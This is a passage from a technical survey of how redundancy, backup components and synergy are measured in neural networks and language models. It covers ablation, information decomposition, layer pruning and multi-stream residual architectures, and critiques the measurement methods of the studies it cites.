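Removing components can still be useful for finding the critical ones. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated the Shapley values of 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image-recognition network. A filter is a unit that responds to one pattern wherever it appears in the image. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. An exact calculation would require testing every subset of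 filters, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders of removal and stopped each one when too few filters remained for the network to work.

### Several valid circuits for one behaviour

OR gates also mean that a behaviour can have more than one valid circuit. Chen and colleagues point out that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour with just one connection from each OR gate, so a method that selects for small circuits discards the rest. A model with ten independent OR gates of two connections each would have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 equally small circuits that work. The one a researcher finds may depend on the order of the search or a random starting point. Chen and colleagues found that circuits varied less between runs when they combined the removal and restoration tests.

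In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted valid circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in several hundred ways, on average. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

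Different circuits can share most of their neurons, so the 85 circuits aren't 85 backups. The networks were also small, with no attention or residual stream, and training one on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to large language models, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears.

Finding one circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour doesn't show that everything outside it is redundant, since another researcher could find a different sufficient circuit and call parts of the first one redundant by the same reasoning. Someone who only wants to predict or control the behaviour may still be satisfied with any circuit that works.

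Even if removing a component hurts a task, the component may not be specific to that task. Li and Subramani ranked components separately for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the components in the top 10 per cent for at least half of the prompts. With one ranking method, these circuits were consistent across prompts, typically covering 89 per cent of the top components for a single prompt. But they weren't specific to their tasks, since a task's own circuit mattered only 0.7 percentage points more to it than another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers.

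Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task but less consistent across prompts. Removing a task's own neurons did 29 points more damage than removing another task's, but the circuit typically included only 4 per cent of the top neurons for a given prompt. A whole MLP layer may be indispensable because every task depends on some part of it, even though the neurons that matter within it change from prompt to prompt.

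### States the model never meets

One objection to all of these tests is that ablation puts the model in states that don't occur in normal use. Zero and mean ablation can insert values that a component never produces, and later components might react to them in ways unrelated to their usual function.

Replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt avoids impossible values for that component, but can still create impossible combinations. If one head's output comes from a prompt about Alice and the rest of the stream comes from a prompt about Mary, later components receive a mixture that perhaps no prompt would produce. The problem grows as researchers remove more components, and measuring interactions requires removing more than one. Shapley values are especially affected because, on average, half of the other components are missing when a component is added.

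Ablating a component can give the rest of the model an unfamiliar input. Any damage may come from that input instead of the loss of the component's function, which can make the component seem more important than it is. Compensation may also be a reaction to the unfamiliar input, in which case the component may be less replaceable than it seems.

Controls can address part of this. Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of components of the same size and makeup, which shows how much damage any disruption of that scale would do. Ye found similar results with zero and mean ablation, but both can create unnatural states, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments are more convincing because later components still compensated when the signal stayed within its normal range.

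The objection matters little to an engineer who wants to prune a model, because the pruned model will always run without the removed heads. It matters more to someone who wants to know how the intact model works. Evidence from undamaged runs is especially valuable for that purpose. For example, Rushing and Nanda found that backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text when no other head is missing.

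## Shared, unique and joint information

Researchers can also look for redundancy without removing any components. They record what components do over many normal runs, then use information theory to calculate how much can be learned from the recordings about something, such as the language of the text or the model's answer. On this approach, two components are redundant if they give the same information about it, but that doesn't necessarily mean either could replace the other.

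### Dividing up information

The mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. In symbols,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, called its entropy, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is what remains on average once $X$ is known. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If half of a set of texts are in French and half in English, and a head's output always reveals which, the output carries 1 bit about the language. If every text is in French, no component carries any information about the language, whatever it writes.

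With two sources, we may also want to know how much of their information overlaps. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing it into parts, a method now called partial information decomposition. Redundant information $R$ is available from either source, unique information $U_1$ or $U_2$ from only one of them, and synergistic information $S$ only from both together:

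$$I(Y;X_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(Y;X_2) = R + U_2,$$
$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

If both sources are copies of the same coin toss and the target is that toss, either source gives 1 bit about the target and the other adds nothing, so the whole bit is redundant. If the sources are instead two separate tosses and the target is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one is heads, either toss alone leaves the target at even odds. The two together determine it, so the whole bit is synergistic.

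*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example that contains shared, unique and joint information. The target is three independent bits. One source holds the first bit, the second bit and an encrypted version of the third. The other holds the second bit and the encryption key.

| Example | Bits from source 1 | Bits from source 2 | Bits from both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
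|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Halder and colleagues' example | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Before 2010, researchers usually added up the information the two sources provide separately and subtracted the information they provide together. As *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains, the result equals redundancy minus synergy. In the last example it is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, even though there is one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy.

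In 1999, the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman used measures of this kind to study degeneracy. They defined a network's redundancy as the sum of the information each element shares with the network's output, minus the information the whole network shares with that output. With only two elements, this redundancy is again $R - S$. Their separate measure of degeneracy is high if many different groups of elements can affect the output in similar ways but also have independent effects.

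### Rival definitions of redundancy

The decomposition has four unknown parts but only three equations, so it needs a separate definition of one part. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking, for each possible value of the target, the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about it, and then averaging over all values.

This rule can assign redundancy to sources that have nothing in common. Suppose the sources are two independent coin tosses and the target is the pair of results. Each source reveals 1 bit about every outcome, so the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy. It also gives 1 bit of synergy. The definition that Halder and colleagues use starts with unique information instead. This is the least information about the target that one source could add to the other, across all joint distributions that preserve each source's own relationship to the target.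 In the coin example, this definition gives 2 bits of unique information and no redundancy or synergy.

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and report no consensus on which is best. Some reasonable requirements are incompatible. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with three or more sources, no definition can at once satisfy Williams and Beer's basic rules, keep every part non-negative and give independent sources no redundancy in the coin example. Two researchers could therefore disagree about how much redundancy the same recordings contain without either making a mistake.

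### A synergistic core

The most ambitious application to language models so far is *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, January 2026). The researchers gave models six kinds of prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. While a model generated 100 tokens in response, they recorded the norm (length) of each attention head's output vector at each token.

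For every pair of heads, the researchers calculated how well the two norms at one token predict the two norms at the next. At each token, information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations across the two tokens. They used only the information that is redundant at both tokens and the information that is synergistic at both. They averaged each over all the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads on both averages, and subtracted one rank from the other.

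In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, attention heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The researchers call the middle region a synergistic core and compare it to a similar pattern in the human brain. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite when they analysed its experts, the alternative MLP blocks from which the model selects a few for each token. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

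The definition of redundancy matters here too. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that the study, which Rosas co-authored, defined redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. They note that this is only an upper bound outside a special case. Suppose two unrelated heads each have a norm that is either high or low, and each head's current norm fully determines its next one, as in the coin example. Under this definition, the sixteen terms include 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, and the other positive and negative terms cancel out. A pair of heads can therefore score as highly synergistic just because each follows its own steady pattern.

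Riedl and Rosas defend the study's conclusions but point out that it covers only pairs. If a result depended on three heads jointly, as in a three-way XOR, it could not be detected from any pair.

### Norms, shared inputs and unread signals

This method has further problems in the residual stream because a norm contains no direction. Suppose one head writes (1, 0) and another writes (0, 1) whenever the text is a question, and both write nothing otherwise. Their norms always match, so the heads look perfectly redundant, but a component that reads only the first number receives nothing from the second head. Norms can also miss all of the information in a head's output. If a head writes (1, 0) for "yes" and (−1, 0) for "no", the norm is always 1 and carries no information about the answer, even though the direction fully determines it.

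Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. They also measured it before applying the head's output matrix, so two heads with the same norm may add vectors of very different sizes to the stream.

Another problem is that heads in any transformer have common inputs, because they all read from the stream. If a comma makes 20 heads more active, their norms rise and fall together even if each head does something different with the comma. The result for Pythia-1B partly answers this objection, because its heads already shared a stream at the start of training, when the pattern was absent. But training also changes what the stream contains and which parts each head reads, so common inputs could still explain some of the pattern that emerges.

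Finally, two heads may both encode the language of a text in directions that no later component reads. The study's decomposition can't detect this because its target is the heads' own future norms, not a later component's input or the model's answer.

### What the ablations add

One defence of the method is that its rankings predict the effects of interventions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that removing heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the output probabilities more than removing them in random order. They also added noise to the weights of the top 25 per cent of heads and tested the models on competition mathematics. Noise in the most synergistic heads reduced accuracy much more than noise in random heads, and noise in the most redundant heads reduced it least.

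A training experiment gave a similar result. The researchers used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train only half of the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at a time. Over five runs of each kind, training the more synergistic half raised accuracy more than training a random half or the more redundant half. With supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

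These results are good evidence that the ranking tracks something important in the model, but it may not be synergy. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model. Middle-layer heads might matter more for other reasons. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would test this.

The ablations also don't show that the important heads work jointly. That would require measuring the interactions between them. Adding noise to the redundant heads has little effect. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to the robustness that redundancy provides, but the effect would also be small if these heads were irrelevant.

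### Triples of attention heads

The statistics are harder for groups of more than two heads. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, treats heads as players in a game and scores every group of heads in a layer. Under several simplifying assumptions, the scores depend only on the entropies of the heads' attention patterns. Bouchaffra estimated these entropies by recording which positions each head attended to most on 500 mathematics problems. The score for a pair is the mutual information between its two heads. Every triple had a negative score, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy among the three heads.

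The sample is too small to support this conclusion. With 500 examples, an estimated entropy can't exceed the natural logarithm of 500, or 6.215 nats. Each example produces a sequence of positions, so few sequences are likely to repeat. If no sequence repeats for either of two heads, each head's estimated entropy is 6.215 and so is their joint entropy. Their estimated mutual information is then 6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215, even if the heads are unrelated. Nearly all pairs of heads in the first layer of BERT scored 6.215.

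The score for triples has the same problem. It adds the three single entropies, subtracts the three pair entropies, adds the joint entropy of all three and reverses the sign of the total. If every entropy is at the ceiling, the result is −6.215, again whether or not the heads are related. For three heads in GPT-2's first layer, Bouchaffra reports −5.403, which is what the formula gives if one head's entropy is 5.403 and every other entropy is at the ceiling. That also fits the lowest pair score in that layer, about 5.4.

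Bouchaffra also used the scores to prune GPT-2. Removing the 20 per cent of heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing heads at random raised it to about 38. This result doesn't support the claim about triples, because the pruning score leaves triples out. The score adds a head's own entropy to half of its mutual information with each of the other heads in its layer, so a head that shares more information with others counts as more important. If mutual information measured replaceability, a pruning method should count such a head as less important.

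### Statistical and causal redundancy

Even a perfect statistical measure, with full output vectors and unlimited data, could not show whether one component can replace another. Suppose A and B each write 1 when a text is a question and 0 when it isn't. They carry exactly the same information, so all of it is redundant by any of these definitions. If a later component computes A OR B, removing one of them doesn't change the result, but if it computes A AND B, the model needs both.

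In both cases, the later component fires for every question and for nothing else during normal runs, so no recording of those runs could distinguish the two cases. Riedl and Rosas call redundancy "inherently robust", but here it is robust only if half the usual signal is enough for the later component.

A head can also back up another head without sharing information with it. If the backup head writes the same vector in every normal run, its output carries no information, so the two heads share none. The backup may still take over the other head's work when that head is ablated.

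Qin, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) used both a statistical and a causal label in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, a study of models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that aren't there. They replaced each head's output with random noise of the same mean and spread, and measured how much the direction of the residual stream changed immediately afterwards. They called a head "causally redundant" if its effect was more than three standard deviations below its layer's average.

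Qin and colleagues then masked the image and the text and measured how much each remaining head's own output changed. They called heads whose output barely changed "information redundant". They separate the two steps because a head may contain rich information but have negligible influence on the model's output.

Both labels identify heads that do little rather than heads that duplicate others, so neither test would label two heads redundant if they made identical large writes. The causal test also measures the stream only just after the head's own layer, so it would miss a small write in a direction that a later component is very sensitive to. Because the cutoff depends on the layer's average, a layer in which every head was equally dispensable would contain no causally redundant heads.

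### Defining redundancy by intervention

One response to this mismatch is to keep the three categories but define them by what happens when components are missing. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, do this by measuring how much a component helps in different partial versions of a model. Let $L(C)$ be the model's error when only the components in the set $C$ work normally. Adding component $i$ reduces the error by

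$$G_i(C) = L(C) - L(C\cup\{i\}).$$

The three parts come from the smallest gain, the largest gain and the gain when no other component in the test is working:

$$U_i = \min_C G_i(C), \quad R_i = G_i(\varnothing) - U_i, \quad S_i = \max_C G_i(C) - G_i(\varnothing).$$

A component's redundancy is how much other components can reduce its usefulness, and its synergy is how much they can increase it. Component A has the following scores in the three gates from the ablation examples.

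| Gate | Gain from A alone | Gain from A when B works | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADD | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This separates OR from AND, which the Shapley value could not do. It also depends on how the reader responds, unlike a decomposition of A's and B's outputs alone.

Aghilar and colleagues use a three-way XOR to show why a single number per pair isn't enough. The output is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, so someone who knows any two inputs still has only a 50% chance of guessing the output. Some standard pair scores are therefore zero, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus ¼. The new method gives each input a synergy of ½ and no unique or redundant part. Aghilar and colleagues don't claim that pair scores fail for every system.

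They then tested ten heads from GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit in all 1,024 combinations, replacing the missing heads with their average outputs. To score each pair, they took the largest positive and negative interactions across all combinations of the other heads. Induction heads and inhibition heads had strong synergy, averaging 0.383, and an average redundancy of only 0.003. A head that detects repeated names and an induction head had no synergy and a redundancy of 0.226, which suggests that either can partly replace the other.

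The results are less clear for pairs of heads with the same role. Aghilar and colleagues describe such pairs as mainly redundant, but in this test the name movers scored 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, and the inhibition heads scored 0.200 and 0.039. When they extended the analysis to all 26 heads in the circuit, the same six pairs of inhibition heads scored 0.148 for synergy and 0.158 for redundancy. Whether a pair appears mainly synergistic or mainly redundant can therefore depend on which heads are included in the test.

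The scores also depend on extreme cases. In the smaller test, the other nine heads can be combined in 512 ways, and a single combination sets each head's minimum. One name mover had a unique part of −1.214, meaning that adding it to its least favourable combination made the model worse. Aghilar and colleagues interpret this as the behaviour of a backup head, although the head is one of the circuit's three original name movers. The combination responsible for the score may never occur in the intact model.

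As with any ablation, the result depends on what replaces the missing component. Aghilar and colleagues treat the replacement as part of the definition and recommend reporting it. When they changed the replacement in tests on small networks, the redundant and synergistic scores each moved by about 0.1 on average, a fifth of the synergy they calculate for each input in the three-way XOR.

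## Removable layers and models with several streams

Engineers sometimes shrink a model by removing whole layers, which takes out many heads and neurons at once. A residual network can often still work afterward because all its blocks use the same coordinates. Suppose the vector entering a block is (10, 4) and the block adds (0, 1). The next block normally receives (10, 5). If we delete the block that adds (0, 1), the next one receives (10, 4), which is close to its usual input.

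A layer in a plain feedforward network might instead turn (10, 4) into (−3, 7). If we delete that layer, the next one receives (10, 4) and produces useless output, because it was trained on vectors like (−3, 7).

### Ensembles of shallow networks

Veit and colleagues first deleted single blocks from their 54-block image-recognition network, then deleted several at random. The intact network misclassified about 6 per cent of images. The error rose to around 20 per cent with ten blocks missing, and performance dropped severely with 20 missing. Swapping pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually.

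A gradual decline is typical of an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models, because losing one model barely shifts the average. Veit and colleagues proposed that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks, one for each path through its blocks. To test whether the long paths matter, they retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each training step. The retrained network misclassified 5.96 per cent of images and the ordinary network 6.10 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

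*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a network 14 layers deep, with ten parallel functions in each block, had an error of 6.42 per cent, close to the 6.37 per cent of a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. This shows that width can replace depth on the task tested, but not that the deeper network's blocks act as independent members of an ensemble.

One anonymous reviewer of the paper by Veit and colleagues pointed out that it never defined an ensemble. Another noted that the expansion into separate paths is exact only if the blocks are linear. A third suggested a simpler explanation for the deletion results, that each block's output is small compared with the sum of all the outputs. This reviewer added that the experiments could not rule out an "echo chamber", in which all the ensemble's members vote the same way.

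The small-output explanation is more convincing because it doesn't require the paths to work independently. Deleting a block from a residual network changes the input to every later block, which can cause self-repair or further damage, whereas removing a member of a true ensemble leaves the other members' predictions unchanged. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, also found that the paths that matter are mostly shorter than half the network's depth at the start of training but become longer as training continues, so the word "shallow" describes them less well later in training.

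### Pruning layers from language models

Two studies in 2024 deleted layers from language models. Men and colleagues ranked layers by a score called Block Influence, and Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of a model's layers with little increase in prediction error. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) summarises these studies as finding that 25 to 50 per cent of layers can be removed.

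Their own tests suggest that fewer layers can be removed. They skipped the layers with the lowest Block Influence first and measured perplexity. Skipping two of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers raised its perplexity from 4.6 to 5.8, and skipping eight raised it to 56.1. In the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B, skipping two layers raised it from 6.5 to 17.9, and skipping eight raised it to 16,091. If perplexity may rise by at most 10 per cent, two of eight models could lose no layers, four could lose one, and two could lose two. The next number tested was four, which raised perplexity by more than 10 per cent in every model.

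The damage also depends on the task. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and four residual streams. Each attention or MLP layer uses four weights to write to the streams, and in one experiment they kept only the two strongest. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed (85.44 to 85.41 per cent), but accuracy on GSM8K, which consists of mathematics word problems, fell from 95.75 to 58.15 per cent. Scores on the other four benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points.

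These are weights within layers, not whole layers, but the result shows that a narrow set of tests can be badly misleading. GSM8K may differ from the other five tests because it requires the model to write out several steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer, while the others are multiple choice.

### Block Influence

Block Influence measures how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream. If $x^{l-1}$ is the stream before layer $l$ and $x^{l}$ is the stream after it, then

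$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \frac{x^{l-1}\cdot x^{l}}{\lVert x^{l-1}\rVert\,\lVert x^{l}\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A layer whose input and output are very similar therefore has a low influence score and is one of the first to be removed.

Suppose the stream is (1, 0) and a layer writes (0, 1). The stream becomes (1, 1), the cosine is 0.71 and the influence is 0.29. If the stream is (10, 0) when the layer makes the same write, it becomes (10, 1), the cosine is 0.995 and the influence is 0.005. Suppose a later neuron fires whenever the second number is above zero. In both cases it fires only because of this write, even if the stream is first divided by its size. Yet the layer's influence is almost sixty times smaller in the second case, because the rest of the stream is larger.

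Scores therefore tend to fall with depth. If every layer writes a vector of the same length at right angles to everything already in the stream, the stream's length after $l$ layers is proportional to $\sqrt{l}$, and

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1-\sqrt{\frac{l-1}{l}}.$$

The second layer then scores 0.29 and the thirty-second scores 0.016, although each contributes an equal amount of something new.

Measurements by Gahtan and colleagues suggest that the effect is large in practice. The average write is 54 per cent as long as the stream in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, but only 18 per cent as long in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. If writes of those sizes were at right angles to the existing stream, their influence scores would be about 0.16 and 0.016.

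A layer's Block Influence score can also be too high. A layer that adds (0, 5) to (1, 0) changes the stream's direction a lot, but the change contributes little if no later component uses the second number. Block Influence takes little compute and helps choose which layers to try removing, but only running the shortened model shows whether it works well without them.

### Effective depth

Gahtan and colleagues wanted to measure how many distinct states the stream passes through across the layers. They gave each model 10,000 passages of text and used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the stream at different layers. CKA scores how similarly two layers arrange the same texts relative to one another, from 0 if the arrangements are unrelated to 1 if they match apart from a rotation or a change of scale.

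Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the stream after layer $i$ and the stream after layer $j$, which is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same layer. The effective depth of a model with $L$ layers is then

$$D = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}},$$

or 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs, with each layer also paired with itself. It equals $L$ if every layer's stream is unrelated to every other's, and 1 if they all match.

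An effective depth close to 1 seems to suggest that most layers do nothing, but addition alone makes it low. Suppose three layers each write an equal amount of completely new information. The stream after the first layer makes up half of the stream after the second, so their similarity is 1/2. Likewise, the similarity is 2/3 between the second and third layers and 1/3 between the first and third. Counting each pair in both orders and each layer with itself, the nine similarities add up to 6, so $D$ is 9/6 = 1.5. In general, this ideal case gives

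$$D = \frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is always less than 2. A model with 100 layers, none of which repeated any other, would have an effective depth of 1.98.

Fifteen of the 16 language models that Gahtan and colleagues tested fell below this reference, by 21 to 44 per cent. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, also fell below it when the researchers gave each token's vector the same length before averaging. The shortfall remained after they allowed for differences in the size of the layers' writes. It arises largely because different layers' writes are correlated. Correlated writes may be duplicates or successive steps of one computation.

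Gahtan and colleagues also compared trained models with copies that had random weights. Effective depth divided by the number of layers differed by at most 0.018 between the two, so they conclude that architecture and initialisation largely determine its order of magnitude. This is a good reason not to treat a low score as a sign of wasted training. But the division makes every deep model's score small, which hides differences that matter on the undivided scale, where the ideal is just under 2. Qwen3.5-2B scores about 1.5 with random weights and 1.1 after training, while Llama-3.1-8B scores about 1.1 with random weights and 1.5 after training. Training made the stream's states more alike in the Qwen model and more varied in the Llama model.

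The researchers tested the role of addition directly by training small 12-layer models that multiply the stream by a constant before each write. A constant of 0.75 left the effective depth almost unchanged at about 1.1. A constant of 0.25 raised it to about 3.2, but the model learned little more than how often each character occurs. In these models, the similarity between layers seems to result partly from the stream carrying information far enough for training to work.

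Effective depth is also a poor guide to which layers to remove. Gahtan and colleagues ranked Llama's layers by how much each one changed the effective depth. Skipping two layers chosen by this ranking raised perplexity to 662, compared with 5.8 when they chose the layers by Block Influence.

### Giving a model several streams

If sharing one sum is what makes redundancy hard to define, giving a model more than one should help. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. Let the rows of $X_l$ be the streams at one token position. An attention or MLP layer $F$ updates them as follows:

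$$X_{l+1} = H^{\mathrm{res}}X_l + (H^{\mathrm{post}})^{\top}F(H^{\mathrm{pre}}X_l).$$

The read weights $H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ combine the streams into one vector for the layer to process. The write weights $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ determine how much of the layer's output goes to each stream. The mixer $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ moves information between streams without passing it through the layer. The model computes all three partly from the current token.

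If two writes point in the same direction but are in different streams, a later layer can read one more strongly by giving its stream a larger read weight. This isn't possible with a single stream. The layer still receives only one vector, however, so the signals merge when it reads them.

Unrestricted mixers make training unstable because their effects multiply. A mixer that enlarged the streams by 10 per cent at each of 86 steps would enlarge them by a factor of about 3,600. DeepSeek's manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) therefore use only doubly stochastic matrices, which have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Such a matrix never amplifies the signal (*cmHC*, 2026). If two streams hold 4 and 0, and the mixer exchanges a quarter of each, they become 3 and 1, which still add up to 4.

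A second round of the same mixing gives 2.5 and 1.5. Repeated mixing makes the streams more alike, so they stay separate only if the mixers are close to the identity matrix, which leaves every stream unchanged.

### One dominant stream or several

Adding streams to a model does not guarantee that they will carry separate signals. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found that small four-stream models came to rely mainly on one stream, which supplied most of each layer's input and received most of its output. After the earliest layers, the mixers were close to the identity, meaning that they passed each stream on almost unchanged. When they trained models with five sixths of the mixers fixed at the identity, perplexity on held-out text went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one.

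They suspect this happens because the streams start as exact copies, so a small early advantage for one can grow. Scaling the copies slightly differently at the start reduced the imbalance and generally improved the models' predictions.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash makes more use of its streams. Zhao and colleagues calculated an effective number of streams from the share $p_j$ of a layer's read or write weight that goes to stream $j$:

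$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}.$$

This measure is 1 if one stream has all the weight and 4 if the weight is equal. It averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, but the dominant stream changed with depth. The streams started as copies but diverged almost immediately, and the average cosine between them fell from 1 at the start to about 0.4 over the later layers.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the trained model without retraining it.

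| Change to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Keep the three largest read weights | 2.4% |
| Keep the three largest write weights | 2.7% |
| Keep the two largest read weights | 12.1% |
| Keep the two largest write weights | 14.0% |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |

The model can therefore do without the weakest link at every layer, but this doesn't mean one of the four streams is redundant, because each stream is the weakest at some layers and dominant at others. The early mixers matter much more than the late ones, but they don't have to vary with each token. Replacing each early mixer with its own average raised perplexity by only 0.2 per cent.

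### Removing and restoring streams

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested whether one stream can stand in for another. They trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters. For each pair of streams, they set both to zero at one layer and measured how far the output probabilities moved, using KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical. They then restored one of the two streams to its normal value and calculated

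$$\text{recovery} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{one stream still missing})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{both missing})}.$$

If removing both streams gives a divergence of 2 and restoring one lowers it to 0.5, the recovery is 75 per cent. The researchers fixed the mixing matrices at their values from the normal run, so the model could not respond by mixing the streams differently.

They distinguished three patterns. If restoring either stream repairs most of the damage, the two are redundant. If one repairs much more than the other, the model uses them unequally. If neither repairs the damage alone but both do together, they are complementary, as in an AND gate. These are the average recoveries over all layers:

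| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 25.7 |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 5.8 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% | 4.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% | 22.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% | 15.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% | 1.3 |

Peng and colleagues classify streams 0 and 2 as redundant and streams 1 and 3 as unequally used, although the streams in each pair have similar representations by CKA. This is good evidence that similarity between streams doesn't show how much the model depends on each. Peng and colleagues found no complementary pairs. Stream 1 is less useful than the other stream in each of its pairs, so most of the inequality in the table comes from it.

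The evidence for redundancy is weaker. Streams 2 and 3 are even more closely matched than streams 0 and 2, and their recoveries are only slightly lower, so streams 0 and 2 don't clearly stand out as the redundant pair. A high recovery can also occur when neither stream replaces the other, because KL divergence doesn't grow in proportion to the change in the logits.

Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and removing either of two streams shifts the difference between their logits by 0.2 in the same direction. Removing both shifts it by 0.4. The divergence is 0.005 nats with one stream missing and 0.020 with both missing, so restoring either stream gives a recovery of 75 per cent. If each stream shifts the difference by 4 instead, the recovery is 60 per cent. In both cases the effects on the logits add, as in the ADD gate. We might therefore see recoveries of 60 to 75 per cent without any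 replacement, and streams 0 and 2 are only a little above that range. Measuring the change in logits as well would help separate the two explanations.

### Keeping every write separate

Attention Residuals go further by replacing the running total altogether. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, object that the standard stream gives every layer's output the same weight, so the stream keeps growing and each layer's contribution becomes more diluted. In their design, each layer chooses its own weights for the embedding and all earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the input to layer $l$ as

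$$a_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{l,i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\!\big(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}.$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $q_l$ is a learned vector for layer $l$. The weights are positive and sum to 1. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the earlier outputs as "individually addressable", since a layer can give one output a large weight and another almost none.

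With Attention Residuals, a layer can make up for the removal of a duplicate without changing what it writes. Suppose two layers each write 1 along the same direction, and a later layer reads only these two outputs. In a standard stream, the later layer receives 2, or 1 if we remove one writer. With Attention Residuals, it gives each output a weight of ½ and receives 1. If we take one output off the list, the other's weight rises to 1 and the later layer still receives 1.

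This works only if the missing output is removed from the list. If we set it to zero, as in zero ablation, it still has a score of 0 and takes some of the weight. The later layer then receives only 0.5 if the remaining output also has a score of 0, and 0.95 if the remaining output has a score of 3.

Keeping every output separate also takes more memory, so large models may use a compromise. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that adds up the outputs of four consecutive transformer layers in the usual way and keeps only the totals separate. Writes within the same group therefore still merge.

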